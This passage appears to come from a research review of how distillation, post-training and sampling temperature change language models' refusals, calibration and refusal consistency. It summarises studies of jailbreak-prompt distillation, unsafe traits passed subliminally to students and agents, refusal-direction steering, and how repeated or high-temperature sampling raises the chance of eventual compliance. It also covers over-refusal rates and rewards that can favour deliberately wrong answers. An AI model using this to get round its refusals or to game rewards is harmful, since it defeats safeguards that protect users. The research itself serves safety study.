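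The distilled models refused more often on some prompts and less often on others. On questions about events after their training data ended, where declining to answer is usually right, they refused 8.15% of the time, compared with 24.52% for the chat models. Uniform sharpening should not raise a refusal rate from 0.52% to 32%, and uniform broadening would not explain why refusals fell on the questions about later events.

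The size of the change also doesn't reliably predict its effect. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters had a KL divergence of 357 nats from its chat model, and a model trained by reinforcement learning had a divergence of 346 nats. Average toxicity rose from 17.7% to 20.3% in the distilled group but reached 31.4% in the reinforcement learning group. This comparison is rough because the toxicity figures are averages over several models, while each divergence is for a single model.

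The study can't show what caused any of these differences, because the models had different teachers, data and amounts of training. The categories also overlap, since DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which represents reinforcement learning, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which represents distillation. The 32% figure shows that distilled models can refuse far too much, but not that distillation caused this.

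### Learning to refuse from a safer teacher

Distilling from a safer teacher doesn't always make the student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training) in ten languages. OpenAI's o1-mini answered them, and three smaller models learned from its answers. The researchers then measured how often each model responded unsafely to 3,150 different prompts. The teacher did so 3.1% of the time. The table gives the students' rates in percent.

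| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three students became less safe, although repeated runs showed that the small change for Llama could be due to chance. Larger students with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe.

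The researchers partly blame "boundary" answers, which made up about a third of the teacher's output. These answers handle a sensitive topic carefully instead of declining, for instance by discussing controversial history or steering a role-play away from danger. A student might imitate the willingness to engage without learning the judgment behind it. Removing these answers made two students safer than before training and reduced the damage to Gemma.

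This result shows that the choice of training data matters a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of width. Simple refusals resemble one another, so removing the boundary answers also made the training data narrower and smaller. The training may also have caused some general forgetting. All three students got worse at grade-school mathematics, and removing the boundary answers mostly didn't fix that.

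Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, had more success with a teacher that would be useless on its own, because it refused 95% to 100% of 805 harmless instructions, including a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. They built it by adding a "refusal direction", a pattern that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, to a model's internal activations.

The student started as the same model without the added direction. It wrote its own responses to 100 harmful prompts, and the teacher scored them. The training minimized reverse KL over only 50 tokens associated with refusing, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The table shows the average rate of unsafe responses across seven safety tests and the rate of refusals on the harmless instructions, both in percent.

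| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The students learned to refuse harmful requests without learning to refuse nearly everything, as the teacher did. This is probably because their training included no harmless prompts, and so no examples of the teacher refusing them. But the two Qwen models, which had the largest safety gains, also refused nearly twice as many harmless instructions as before, though this was only 11 to 14 more prompts out of 805. These counts come from a search for stock refusal phrases.

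The method's success depends heavily on which tokens gain probability. In one failed variant, the researchers chose the 50 tokens using text from the ordinary model instead of the refusing teacher, and most were formatting tokens such as line breaks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and its rate of unsafe responses on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

Li and colleagues also found that reverse KL preserved ability in mathematics and programming better than forward KL, by 4.3 points on average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at temperature 0. But they compared only those abilities, so the result doesn't show which direction of KL makes refusals more reliable.

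### Traits that pass through harmless data

A student can also pick up a teacher's faults from text that doesn't display them, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a fault transfers to the student. They weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting the refusal direction from its activations, and had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained one student on these answers and a control student on answers the unmodified teacher gave to the same prompts.

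The transfer ratio is the difference between the two students' rates of unsafe responses, divided by the difference between the two teachers' rates. A ratio of 0 means none of the change passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that produced an unsafe response.

| Strength of the change | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student |
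|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

For Qwen, the ratio reached (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Llama inherited almost nothing until its teacher was badly compromised, and then the ratio rose to between 0.25 and 0.32. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's responses to the harmful test requests were garbled, so the ratio of 0.25, measured at a strength of 0.20, is more reliable.

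The control students show that fine-tuning itself raised the unsafe rate by only one or two points, so the rest of the increase came from the change to the teacher. Width is unlikely to explain it, because both teachers used greedy decoding and gave one answer to each prompt. Other disturbances to the teacher's activations might have a similar effect, since the researchers did not try a random direction for comparison.

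*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behavior passed from teacher to student in agents that use software tools, even after the training data was filtered. Unsafe behavior rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the tool calls were executed, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control student trained on data in the same format. The effect varied widely between training runs. The student's general abilities hardly changed. It scored 73.2% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 70.4% for the baseline, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the problem.

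### Templates, fine-tuning and the direction of KL

Distillation can weaken a student's refusals even when the teacher is normal and the data is harmless. In September 2026, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled three models on a public set of ordinary instructions (*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*). Half of the training signal came from the dataset's own answers and half from matching a larger model's probabilities under forward KL. They trained some students with the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and others on plain text. They then tested every student in the main comparison on harmful requests in the chat format.

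Using the chat template during distillation generally made the loss of safety worse. Gemma-2-2B-IT complied with 16.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, before distillation and 19.2% after distillation on plain text. After distillation with the chat template, it complied with 51.4%. One possible reason is that plain-text training mostly changes how a model handles plain text. When the researchers tested the students in plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of the requests, about twice the original model's rate.

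Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their comparison supports the narrower claim that the large loss requires both the teacher and the student to use the chat template. Otherwise, Gemma's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 16.9% and 19.2%.

The experiment also compares distillation with fine-tuning, in which other students learned only from the dataset's answers, without a teacher. The table gives compliance rates in percent for students trained with the chat template. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests.

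| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuning, no teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 41.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 29.4 |

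For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, fine-tuning without a teacher did at least as much damage as distillation under forward KL. The teacher's probabilities clearly increased the damage only on HarmBench, for Llama and, to a lesser extent, for Gemma.

The last two columns come closest to testing how width affects safety, because only the direction of the KL changes between them. The data, teacher and template stay the same. Reverse KL gave a lower compliance rate in all six rows, though often by a small margin. Its tendency to concentrate on a few responses might have helped preserve refusals, but in that case combining both directions should have given rates between the two. For Gemma, the combination gave lower rates than either, 38.1% on SORRY-Bench and 13.9% on HarmBench. The students' entropy also wasn't measured, so the reverse KL students may not have been narrower at all.

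Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues varied and measured sharpening while keeping the teacher and questions fixed, but they tested its effect on accuracy in mathematics. To test its effect on safety directly, researchers would train several students on responses sampled from one teacher at different temperatures, using the same prompts and number of examples. They would also have to keep the share of refusals constant, because temperature can affect how often the teacher refuses as well as how much its wording varies.

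## Whether confidence still matches accuracy

Sharpening makes a model give its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. This can mislead people who use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. How much it misleads them depends on the kind of confidence they use.

### Three kinds of confidence

- Answer probability is the probability a model assigns to an answer, such as the letter B on a multiple-choice question.
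- Recurrence is how often the same answer comes up when someone asks the same question many times.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm 80% sure".

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have accurate answer probabilities and still write misleading statements about its certainty. A chatbot's users usually see only the written statements.

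Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. Sampling at T = 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to 0.84, so "yes" appears in about 84 of 100 draws. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so how often an answer appears no longer helps to separate good answers from bad ones. The network hasn't changed, and a developer with access to its logits can still compute the original 0.7.

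Temperature affects stated confidence less directly, because it changes how often the model makes each statement, not the numbers in the statements. If a model writes "90%" in four-fifths of its responses and "60%" in the rest, T = 0.5 raises the share of "90%" to 94% and the average stated confidence from 84% to 88%. If "60%" were the more common statement, the same setting would lower the average.

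For longer responses, measuring how often an answer recurs requires grouping its different wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question at T = 1 and counted "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

### Calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

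ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, or 70%. It gives another 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, or 65%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example is right 68% of the time, so it could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer 68% confidence. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the example scores only 0.53. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends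 on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins and on whether researchers score only the top answer or every option, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

### More accurate but less calibrated

Suppose a model answers many questions, each time giving one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. If those answers are right 70% and 30% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated. If it samples in those proportions, it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

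| Policy | Probability of the top answer | Accuracy of sampled answers | Calibration error of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 58% | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.84 | 64% | 0.14 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 70% | 0.30 |

Sharpening raises accuracy because the model gives the better answer more often. But it also makes the model more confident in that answer, which is still right only 70% of the time, so calibration gets worse.

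A developer can have both benefits by answering greedily and reporting the original 0.7 as the confidence. Training for correct answers can remove that option. If the policy gives the top answer with probability p, its average reward is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, p would still rise to 0.99. Pretraining instead maximizes the log-likelihood of real text, which here is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p) and is highest at p = 0.7. A score that is best when the probability matches the true frequency is called a proper scoring rule.

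Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, measured the trade-off on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They asked each question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives the percentage of questions with consistent answers, then the percentage of those answers that were right.

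| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 53, 81 | 11, 94 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79, 73 | 50, 86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98, 81 | 94, 83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 99, 71 | 98, 71 |

For the Llama-3-8B base model, a consistent answer was a much better sign of correctness at T = 1 than at T = 0.3, but average accuracy was lower (42.8% versus 59.0%). Temperature made little difference for the two largest models. Mixtral gave the same answer nearly every time at either temperature, and more than a quarter of its consistent answers were wrong.

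### Calibration after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into a chatbot through methods such as instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew wide attention to the effect of post-training on calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but after post-training they matched much less closely.

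Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer open models. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) over the probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
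| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 15.8 percentage points on average, and 13.1 of those points remained when the researchers gave the chat models the same plain prompts as the base models. Calibration also worsened when the models were asked to state a percentage for each option, with average ECE rising from an already poor 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the chat models.

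The chat models also rated an answer as 16 to 27 percentage points more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user supplied it, the opposite of what sycophancy would predict. The size of the gap depended on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without retraining. The wording of a question can also matter. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases than the base version.

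Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models start out calibrated. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of text, and pretraining would probably find such a simple improvement. The explanation only holds if the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. In more than 650 tests, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size, while many chat models were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps show which training step harms calibration. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning did better.

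Supervised fine-tuning can still harm calibration. It uses a proper scoring rule, but the training text can differ greatly from the questions in a later test. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made several open models overconfident on MMLU.

Reinforcement learning for correct answers can hide poor calibration by raising accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. The ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. After training, the model was right 63% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. On six other tests, accuracy barely changed and the ECE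 rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy but left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.809 compared with 0.806.

The loss of calibration isn't universal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that post-training improved calibration in the Qwen3 family. This seems to contradict the table above, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter. Tao and colleagues had the models reason briefly first and averaged the token probabilities over the whole response, which partly measures how predictable the wording is. They also asked the models to state their confidence, an instruction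 that base models may be worse at following.

Developers could settle whether current commercial models' confidence still matches their accuracy, but they rarely publish the data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Whether broadening restores calibration

If post-training causes overconfidence by concentrating probability, spreading it out again should help. The simplest way is to fit a single temperature on questions with known answers and use it to rescale the model's answer probabilities. Rescaling doesn't change which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same if the model always gives that answer.

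*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares this with other remedies on four preference-trained models. Each cell gives the ECE of the top answer, first on new questions from the three tests used for fitting, then on ARC-Challenge, a separate science test.

| Model | Before | Fitted temperature | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
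|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.190, 0.101 | 0.024, 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.122, 0.082 | 0.038, 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.101, 0.050 | 0.054, 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.187, 0.112 | 0.065, 0.042 |

The fitted temperature reduced the error in all eight comparisons. This means much of the overconfidence was uniform enough for one number to correct. The correction didn't always work as well on the new test, though. For Olmo 2, it removed more than half of the error on the familiar tests but only an eighth on ARC-Challenge.

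A single temperature can't correct calibration errors that differ between topics. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of two-option questions in mathematics and law, all with 90% confidence, and gets 90% of the mathematics questions and 50% of the law questions right. Its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. A temperature of 2.6 lowers every confidence to 70%, which matches the overall accuracy and brings the ECE to zero. But the model is now 20 points underconfident in mathematics, where it had been calibrated, and still 20 points overconfident in law. Tao and colleagues found real models' confidence more reliable on subjects that depend on reasoning, such as mathematics, than on those that depend on knowledge, such as law and history.

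Changing the temperature also cannot fix a wrong ranking. If a model is right on 50% of the questions where it has 90% confidence and on 80% of those where it has 60%, raising the temperature brings the two confidence levels closer together but never reverses their order. Althoubi found this kind of reversed ranking in Qwen3-8B with reasoning on.

Temperature also can't push confidence in a yes-or-no judgment from above 50% to below it. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-5-mini rated the sense of control expressed in short texts. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.624. Rescaling with a fitted temperature lowered this to 0.351, while Platt scaling, which can also shift all the confidences up or down, lowered it to 0.005. The Brier scores suggest that the model was right only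 about 15% of the time, and that Platt scaling mostly replaced its high confidence with a figure near 15% for every text. Users could see from that figure that the ratings were unreliable, but couldn't use it to pick out the correct ones.

Models are sometimes underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step about mathematics, the most common final answer on the easier problems was almost always right but appeared in far fewer than 100% of the samples. Broadening would make this worse, and moderate sharpening should reduce it.

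Label smoothing broadens a model's output distribution during training by setting the correct answer's target probability slightly below 1 and dividing the remainder among the alternatives. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, this reduced calibration error after instruction tuning with almost no loss of accuracy. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, had found with the older models BERT and RoBERTa that a fitted temperature worked well on tests similar to the training data, while label smoothing helped on unfamiliar ones. Xiao and colleagues found that label smoothing beat the fitted temperature on the unfamiliar test only for Olmo 2.

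Soft Preference Learning also broadens the output distribution, by giving entropy its own coefficient in preference training. Slocum and colleagues applied it to a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and measured answer probabilities on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Compared with the starting model, calibration was worse after ordinary DPO and better after training with more weight on entropy, which gave accuracy similar to DPO's. A fitted temperature might have improved calibration as much, since these answers were single letters and the method's main advantage is on longer text. The method's theoretical guarantee is also about matching raters' preferences, and raters can prefer a wrong answer.

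### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Calibration-aware fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues' method, had a lower ECE than the fitted temperature in six of the eight comparisons. In its basic form, it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. The researchers left out a penalty for calibration error because it made little difference. Unlike a temperature, this training can lower confidence on one kind of question and raise it on another. It also raised accuracy on the familiar tests by one to four points. But on a stricter measure that checks all four options, the fitted temperature had the lower error on those tests for every model.

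A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. It raised accuracy on the familiar tests much further, from 62% to 83% for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu. However, its ECE was higher than the basic version's, even though it included the calibration penalty. On ARC-Challenge it was about as accurate as the basic version. Training on the penalty alone drove a model toward random guessing, with almost no calibration error and 25% accuracy.

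Supervised fine-tuning can also repair some of the damage that reinforcement learning does to calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, it restored calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia, the training data consisted only of the model's own correct responses.

### Rewards for accurate stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly if the model has to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues use the reward

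c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. In the earlier example, the better answer earns 0.49 and the other 0.09.

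Both parts of the reward matter. With the Brier term alone, an answer that is right 70% of the time scores at most −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score can also favor deliberately wrong answers, even when correct answers earn a point, because an answer that is right half the time then averages at most −0.19. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score but rewards only the model's stated confidence in an answer it has already given, which should remove the incentive to answer wrongly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives more general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

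The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA. The separate classifier is a second network that predicts whether each answer is right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
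| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised the AUROC, which a single temperature can't do for stated confidence. The reward mattered more than the prompt, since asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. With the combined reward, ECE on the other tests was still high at 0.21, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers.

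*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training for accuracy and calibration pulls the model's parameters in conflicting directions. This need not contradict the result that one reward can favor both, because that result describes the best possible policy and the conflict arises during training. The paper's method, which separates the two objectives, matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning with much less overconfidence.

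Another obstacle is that models tend to state only a few confidence levels. If a model almost always writes "95%", it rarely writes "40%", so reinforcement learning has few chances to reward that answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model to use a wider range of values, which improved calibration across 16 tests. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a confidence value that the program reads directly from the model instead of sampling a number.

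Broadening helps training find better confidence values, but the ideal distribution is narrow. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains stated confidence with a version of the Brier score and proves that, for any one question, the best policy puts all its probability on the value closest to the true chance of being right. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore state the same confidence each time it was asked the same question. A model that always claims to be 100% sure would do the same, so consistency by itself doesn't show that a model is calibrated.

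## Whether a model refuses the same request every time

A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request today and answer it tomorrow, because each reply is a new random draw. How consistently it refuses depends on the combined probability of all its possible refusals, however they are worded. Temperature affects both whether it refuses and how it words the refusal.

### A decision made in the first few tokens

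*Refusal-Gated Decoding* builds on an earlier finding that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. In all seven open models it tested, a simple classifier could use the network's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal. The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Only 31 of the 8,512 greedy refusals began by complying.

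A test of SafeDecoding gives better evidence than prediction alone that the opening tokens control the rest of the reply. This earlier method uses a safety-tuned model to help choose the first two tokens, then lets the original model continue as usual. The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 2 and requests from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. Changing only the first two tokens raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 86.3% to 99.7%. It also turned most of the model's answers to harmless requests into refusals, cutting the share it answered from 88.1% to 33.9%.

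All seven models ran without a separate reasoning stage. If a model reasons before replying, that reasoning may determine whether it refuses, so the first visible tokens might matter less.

### What temperature does to a two-way choice

Suppose a single token decides between refusing and complying, and the model refuses with probability p at T = 1. At temperature T, the probability becomes

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

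Equivalently, temperature divides the log-odds of refusing by T.

| Refusal probability at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Sharpening makes a model's more likely decision, whether to refuse or comply, even more likely. This helps with a harmful request that the model refuses 90% of the time, but it makes the model comply more often with one that it refuses only 40% of the time. If the model needlessly refuses a harmless question 60% of the time, sharpening can raise that to 69%. Broadening moves the probabilities of refusing and complying toward one half, so it makes common refusals less frequent, whether they are warranted or needless.

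The formula needs adjusting when a decision has several possible opening tokens. Suppose refusals always begin with "I", which has a probability of 0.4, while compliant answers begin with "Sure", "Here" or "Certainly", at 0.2 each. Compliance is more likely overall, even though "I" is the most likely single token. At T = 0.5 the refusal probability rises to 0.57, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.32. If a model has one stock refusal and many ways to start an answer, its refusal probability would therefore fall faster at high temperatures than the two-way formula predicts.

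A small chance of compliance matters more when someone can repeat the request. If each reply complies with probability q, the chance of at least one compliant reply in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for pass@k. For q = 1%, this is 9.6% after ten attempts. By the two-way formula, T = 0.5 would lower this ten-attempt chance to 0.1% and T = 2 would raise it to 62%. Under greedy decoding, repeating the request should make no difference, since the model either always refuses or always complies.

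### How often decisions flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

A request flips if its replies don't all have the same label. Over all 20 replies, the percentage of requests that flipped ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B. Larsen also computed a stability index, the share of replies with the most common label. The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature, followed by the average stability index.

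| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9, 0.986 | 9.9, 0.972 | 11.3, 0.967 | 12.6, 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1, 0.985 | 12.7, 0.961 | 17.2, 0.948 | 23.6, 0.926 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0, 0.967 | 17.6, 0.948 | 18.6, 0.943 | 18.4, 0.945 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2, 0.972 | 15.4, 0.956 | 20.1, 0.941 | 22.8, 0.932 |

Averaged over the models, the flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, and the stability index fell from 0.977 to 0.942. The flip rate changed more because one reply that differs from the other four makes a request count as a flip but lowers its index only to 0.8.

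Flip rates also depend on the number of replies per test. A model that refuses a request 98% of the time would flip in about 10% of tests with five replies and 33% of tests with 20. Two papers can therefore report very different flip rates for equally consistent models.

The three labels raise the count further. When Larsen treated partial answers as compliance, the average flip rate over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Treating them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. These three figures determine what kinds of flips occurred:

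| Labels a request received | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Refusals and partial answers only | 13.5% |
| Partial answers and full compliance only | 7.1% |
| Both refusals and full compliance | 4.3% |

Only about one request in 23 led to an outright refusal on some tries and full compliance on others. More than half of the flips were between a refusal and a partial answer, and two careful readers might disagree about which of those a response is.

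Much of the instability also came from requests on which a model's training may give it little guidance. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword, and those involving copyrighted text had an average stability index of 0.57, compared with 0.99 for those about self-harm. Inconsistent refusals are less worrying when the request is to reproduce song lyrics than when it is about weapons, but both raise the flip rate by the same amount.

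### Less consistent but not more compliant

Replies were least consistent at T = 1, but full compliance was also rarest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that high temperatures produce incoherent replies that fail to help with the harmful request, but did not test this. The explanation is plausible because the program sampled from the whole vocabulary, including its tail of unlikely tokens. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* excluded that tail, and only 0.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies at T = 1 to harmful requests the model normally refused were garbled or impossible to classify.

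Another possible explanation follows from the two-way formula. Raising the temperature makes compliance more common on requests the model usually refuses, but less common on requests it usually answers. If most compliance comes from a small group of requests that the model nearly always answers, total compliance can fall. A higher temperature might also add a warning to an otherwise compliant reply, turning it into a partial answer.

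The effect of temperature also differed by model in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Raising it from 0 to 0.7 always increased average harmfulness in models based on Llama but had no discernible effect in those based on Mistral.

### What a single test can show

Many safety tests sample one reply per request. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often a single reply's label matched the majority label of the five replies at the same temperature. Llama 3.1 70B was the judge this time.

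| Temperature | One reply drawn | Three replies drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

When Larsen pooled the replies from all four temperatures, a single reply matched the majority of the 20 replies 92.5% of the time, and ten replies matched it 97.8% of the time.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each tested reply is also counted in the majority it is compared with. The majority of all five replies matches itself by definition, so that agreement does not show that five replies are enough.

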